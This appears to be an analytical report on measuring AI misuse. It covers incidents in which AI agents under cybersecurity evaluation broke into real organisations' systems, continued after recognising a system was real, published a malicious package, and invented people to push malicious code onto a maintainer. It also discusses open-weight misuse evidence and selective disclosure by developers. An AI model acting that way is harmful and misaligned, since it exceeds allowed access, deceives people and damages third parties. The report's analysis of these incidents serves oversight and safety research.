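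OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 old test runs for similar problems, starting on July 23. By the next day it had found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in total, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

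AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. On July 28, its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

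| Incident | Who detected it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
| Breaches of three organisations, from April | Anthropic, on July 23–24 | Anthropic on July 30 |
| AISI's hacking challenge, July 25–28 | AISI, on July 28 | AISI on August 4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked this behaviour. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's claim. Even if both are right, the incidents are relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who runs downloaded weights without adding filters or monitoring is in much the same position as these testers.

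### Traces of open-weight misuse

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by a model the company could not identify at the time. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in detail but could not tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI later identified the model from its own records. If the agents had been running on downloaded weights, there might have been no records beyond Hugging Face's own, and the model might have remained publicly unidentified.

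Malware that queries a model during an attack leaves better evidence of misuse, because it has to contain the address of the service it calls and often the prompts too. A security firm that obtains a copy can read them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes such malware in live operations, including a program that used Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, through Hugging Face's interface to generate commands for infected Windows computers. This is good evidence that somebody misused an open-weight model, but the attackers were using a hosted copy, which an operator could in principle have monitored. An attacker who writes malware beforehand with a model on a private server needn't leave any mention of the model in the finished program.

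Police can find model files and prompts when they seize a suspect's computer, which makes the link to a particular model fairly secure. But they examine the computers of people they already suspect, so the number of such cases depends partly on police priorities. Child-protection organisations can count illegal synthetic images that circulate online without access to anyone's computer. However, an image may not reveal which model made it, and one person can produce thousands, so image counts don't measure the number of offenders or the amount of open-weight misuse.

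Researchers can also scan the internet for self-hosted models that anyone can reach. These scans find servers whose owners left them exposed, through carelessness or by choice, but miss those behind a password or firewall, which careful criminals are more likely to use. A scan can show that a server would answer a stranger's request, but usually not what its owner does with it.

Altered models on public sharing sites are easier to count, though the number depends on the search. Searching for words such as "uncensored" misses models with less obvious names and includes some whose safeguards still work. One altered model may also appear in ten compressed versions, each with its own page. The hundreds of gpt-oss versions that Transformer reported are evidence that models without safeguards are easy to obtain, but not of how many people have used one for a crime. Researchers and hobbyists download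 them too, and an automated system may download the same file many times.

Attackers may also move to open-weight models after closed developers ban them. Anthropic notes that free software such as PentAGI now provides much of the tooling for automated attacks. If attackers connect such software to a model they host themselves, closed developers can no longer see what they do. A fall in detected misuse of Claude could therefore mean that Anthropic's safeguards deterred attackers, that attackers learned to avoid detection, or that they switched models.

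### Why case counts are not rates

Comparing how often people misuse open-weight and closed models requires dividing harmful uses by total uses for each. Closed developers know roughly how much people use their services, but they rarely publish usage figures that researchers could match to the misuse described in their threat reports. Nobody knows the total for open-weight models, because a person can download the weights once, then run them a million times or give copies to other people without returning to the original site.

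The number of harmful uses is also uncertain. If *M* operations misuse a model, investigators detect each with probability *d*, and each detected case is published with probability *q*, the expected number of published cases is *M* × *d* × *q*. Suppose that 1,000 operations misuse closed models and another 1,000 misuse open-weight ones. If investigators detect 40% of the closed-model operations and 5% of those are published, the expected number of published cases is 20. If they detect only 1% of the open-weight operations but half of those are published, the expected number is 5. Closed models would have four times as many published cases, even though the same number of operations misused each type.

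Estimating the total number of operations from published cases requires knowing the chance that an operation is both detected and published. Five published cases could come from 100 operations if that chance is 5%, or from 5,000 if it is 0.1%. No available evidence establishes the chance for open-weight models.

Even the closed developers count different things. Anthropic studied 832 accounts banned over a year, and OpenAI counted more than 40 networks over 20 months, each of which could include many accounts. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on November 20, 2026 that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. These accounts belonged to campaigns to copy its models by training on their answers. Because that figure isn't about hacking, it doesn't show that OpenAI's models attract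 far more hackers than Anthropic's.

Incident rates from tests aren't comparable either, even though the number of runs is known. Anthropic found breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI ran one unusually hard challenge with open internet access and included unsuccessful attempts in its count. Anthropic searched a large collection of varied tests and reported only successful breaches of real organisations.

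Comparisons within AISI's study are better. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But some runs affected later ones, whose agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some runs, so the task appeared to the agent to have no legitimate solution. The difference is suggestive, but it would be unwise to treat these rates as stable properties of the models.

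Developers and security firms could estimate how much misuse they both miss by comparing their lists of cases. If a developer found 50 operations, security firms found 40, and 10 were on both lists, the developer would have caught a quarter of the firms' cases. If it also caught a quarter of all operations, there would be about 200 in total. This estimate would probably be too low, since large, careless operations are more likely to appear on both lists. Companies that host open-weight models could contribute similar lists, but the method would still miss people who run the weights privately and are never caught.

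### What developers choose to disclose

Developers' reports of misuse may be partly advertising. A company that exposes a spy ring also shows that its model is powerful and its security team is competent. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case described in its September report. The report can't include campaigns that Anthropic never noticed, and the company has less reason to publicise one that it noticed too late.

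Developers do publish embarrassing cases, but they don't always have much choice. By the time OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the victim had announced the breach, reported it to the police and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its role secret. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so probably only Anthropic and Irregular knew of them. Still, Anthropic published nine days after its main competitor had admitted something worse, and it stressed the differences between the two cases.

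OpenAI limited what METR could examine. The agreed dates ran from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warnings in May, and METR was not to assess how OpenAI had investigated the incident or planned to prevent another. OpenAI disclosed the missed warnings in its own report. It says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were brought in to validate key findings, but METR did not check the report's claims. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report mentions.

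METR acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. If a respected evaluator feels this pressure when the facts are already public, the effect could be stronger in cases that only the developer knows about.

Public reports undercount misuse of closed models because developers disclose cases selectively, and misuse of open-weight models because much private use leaves developers nothing to detect. The unreported share of misuse seems likely to be larger for open-weight models, since a closed developer can withhold only the cases it has detected. This judgement is based on who holds the logs, and no published count can confirm it.

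Outside investigators could fill in some of what incident reports leave out if they had enough access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks they need: complete transcripts or the environments in which incidents occurred, interviews with staff, permission to run the models involved, and tools to search the training data for similar behaviour. With an open-weight model, an investigator could run the same weights without permission, but would have to get the transcripts from whoever used it.
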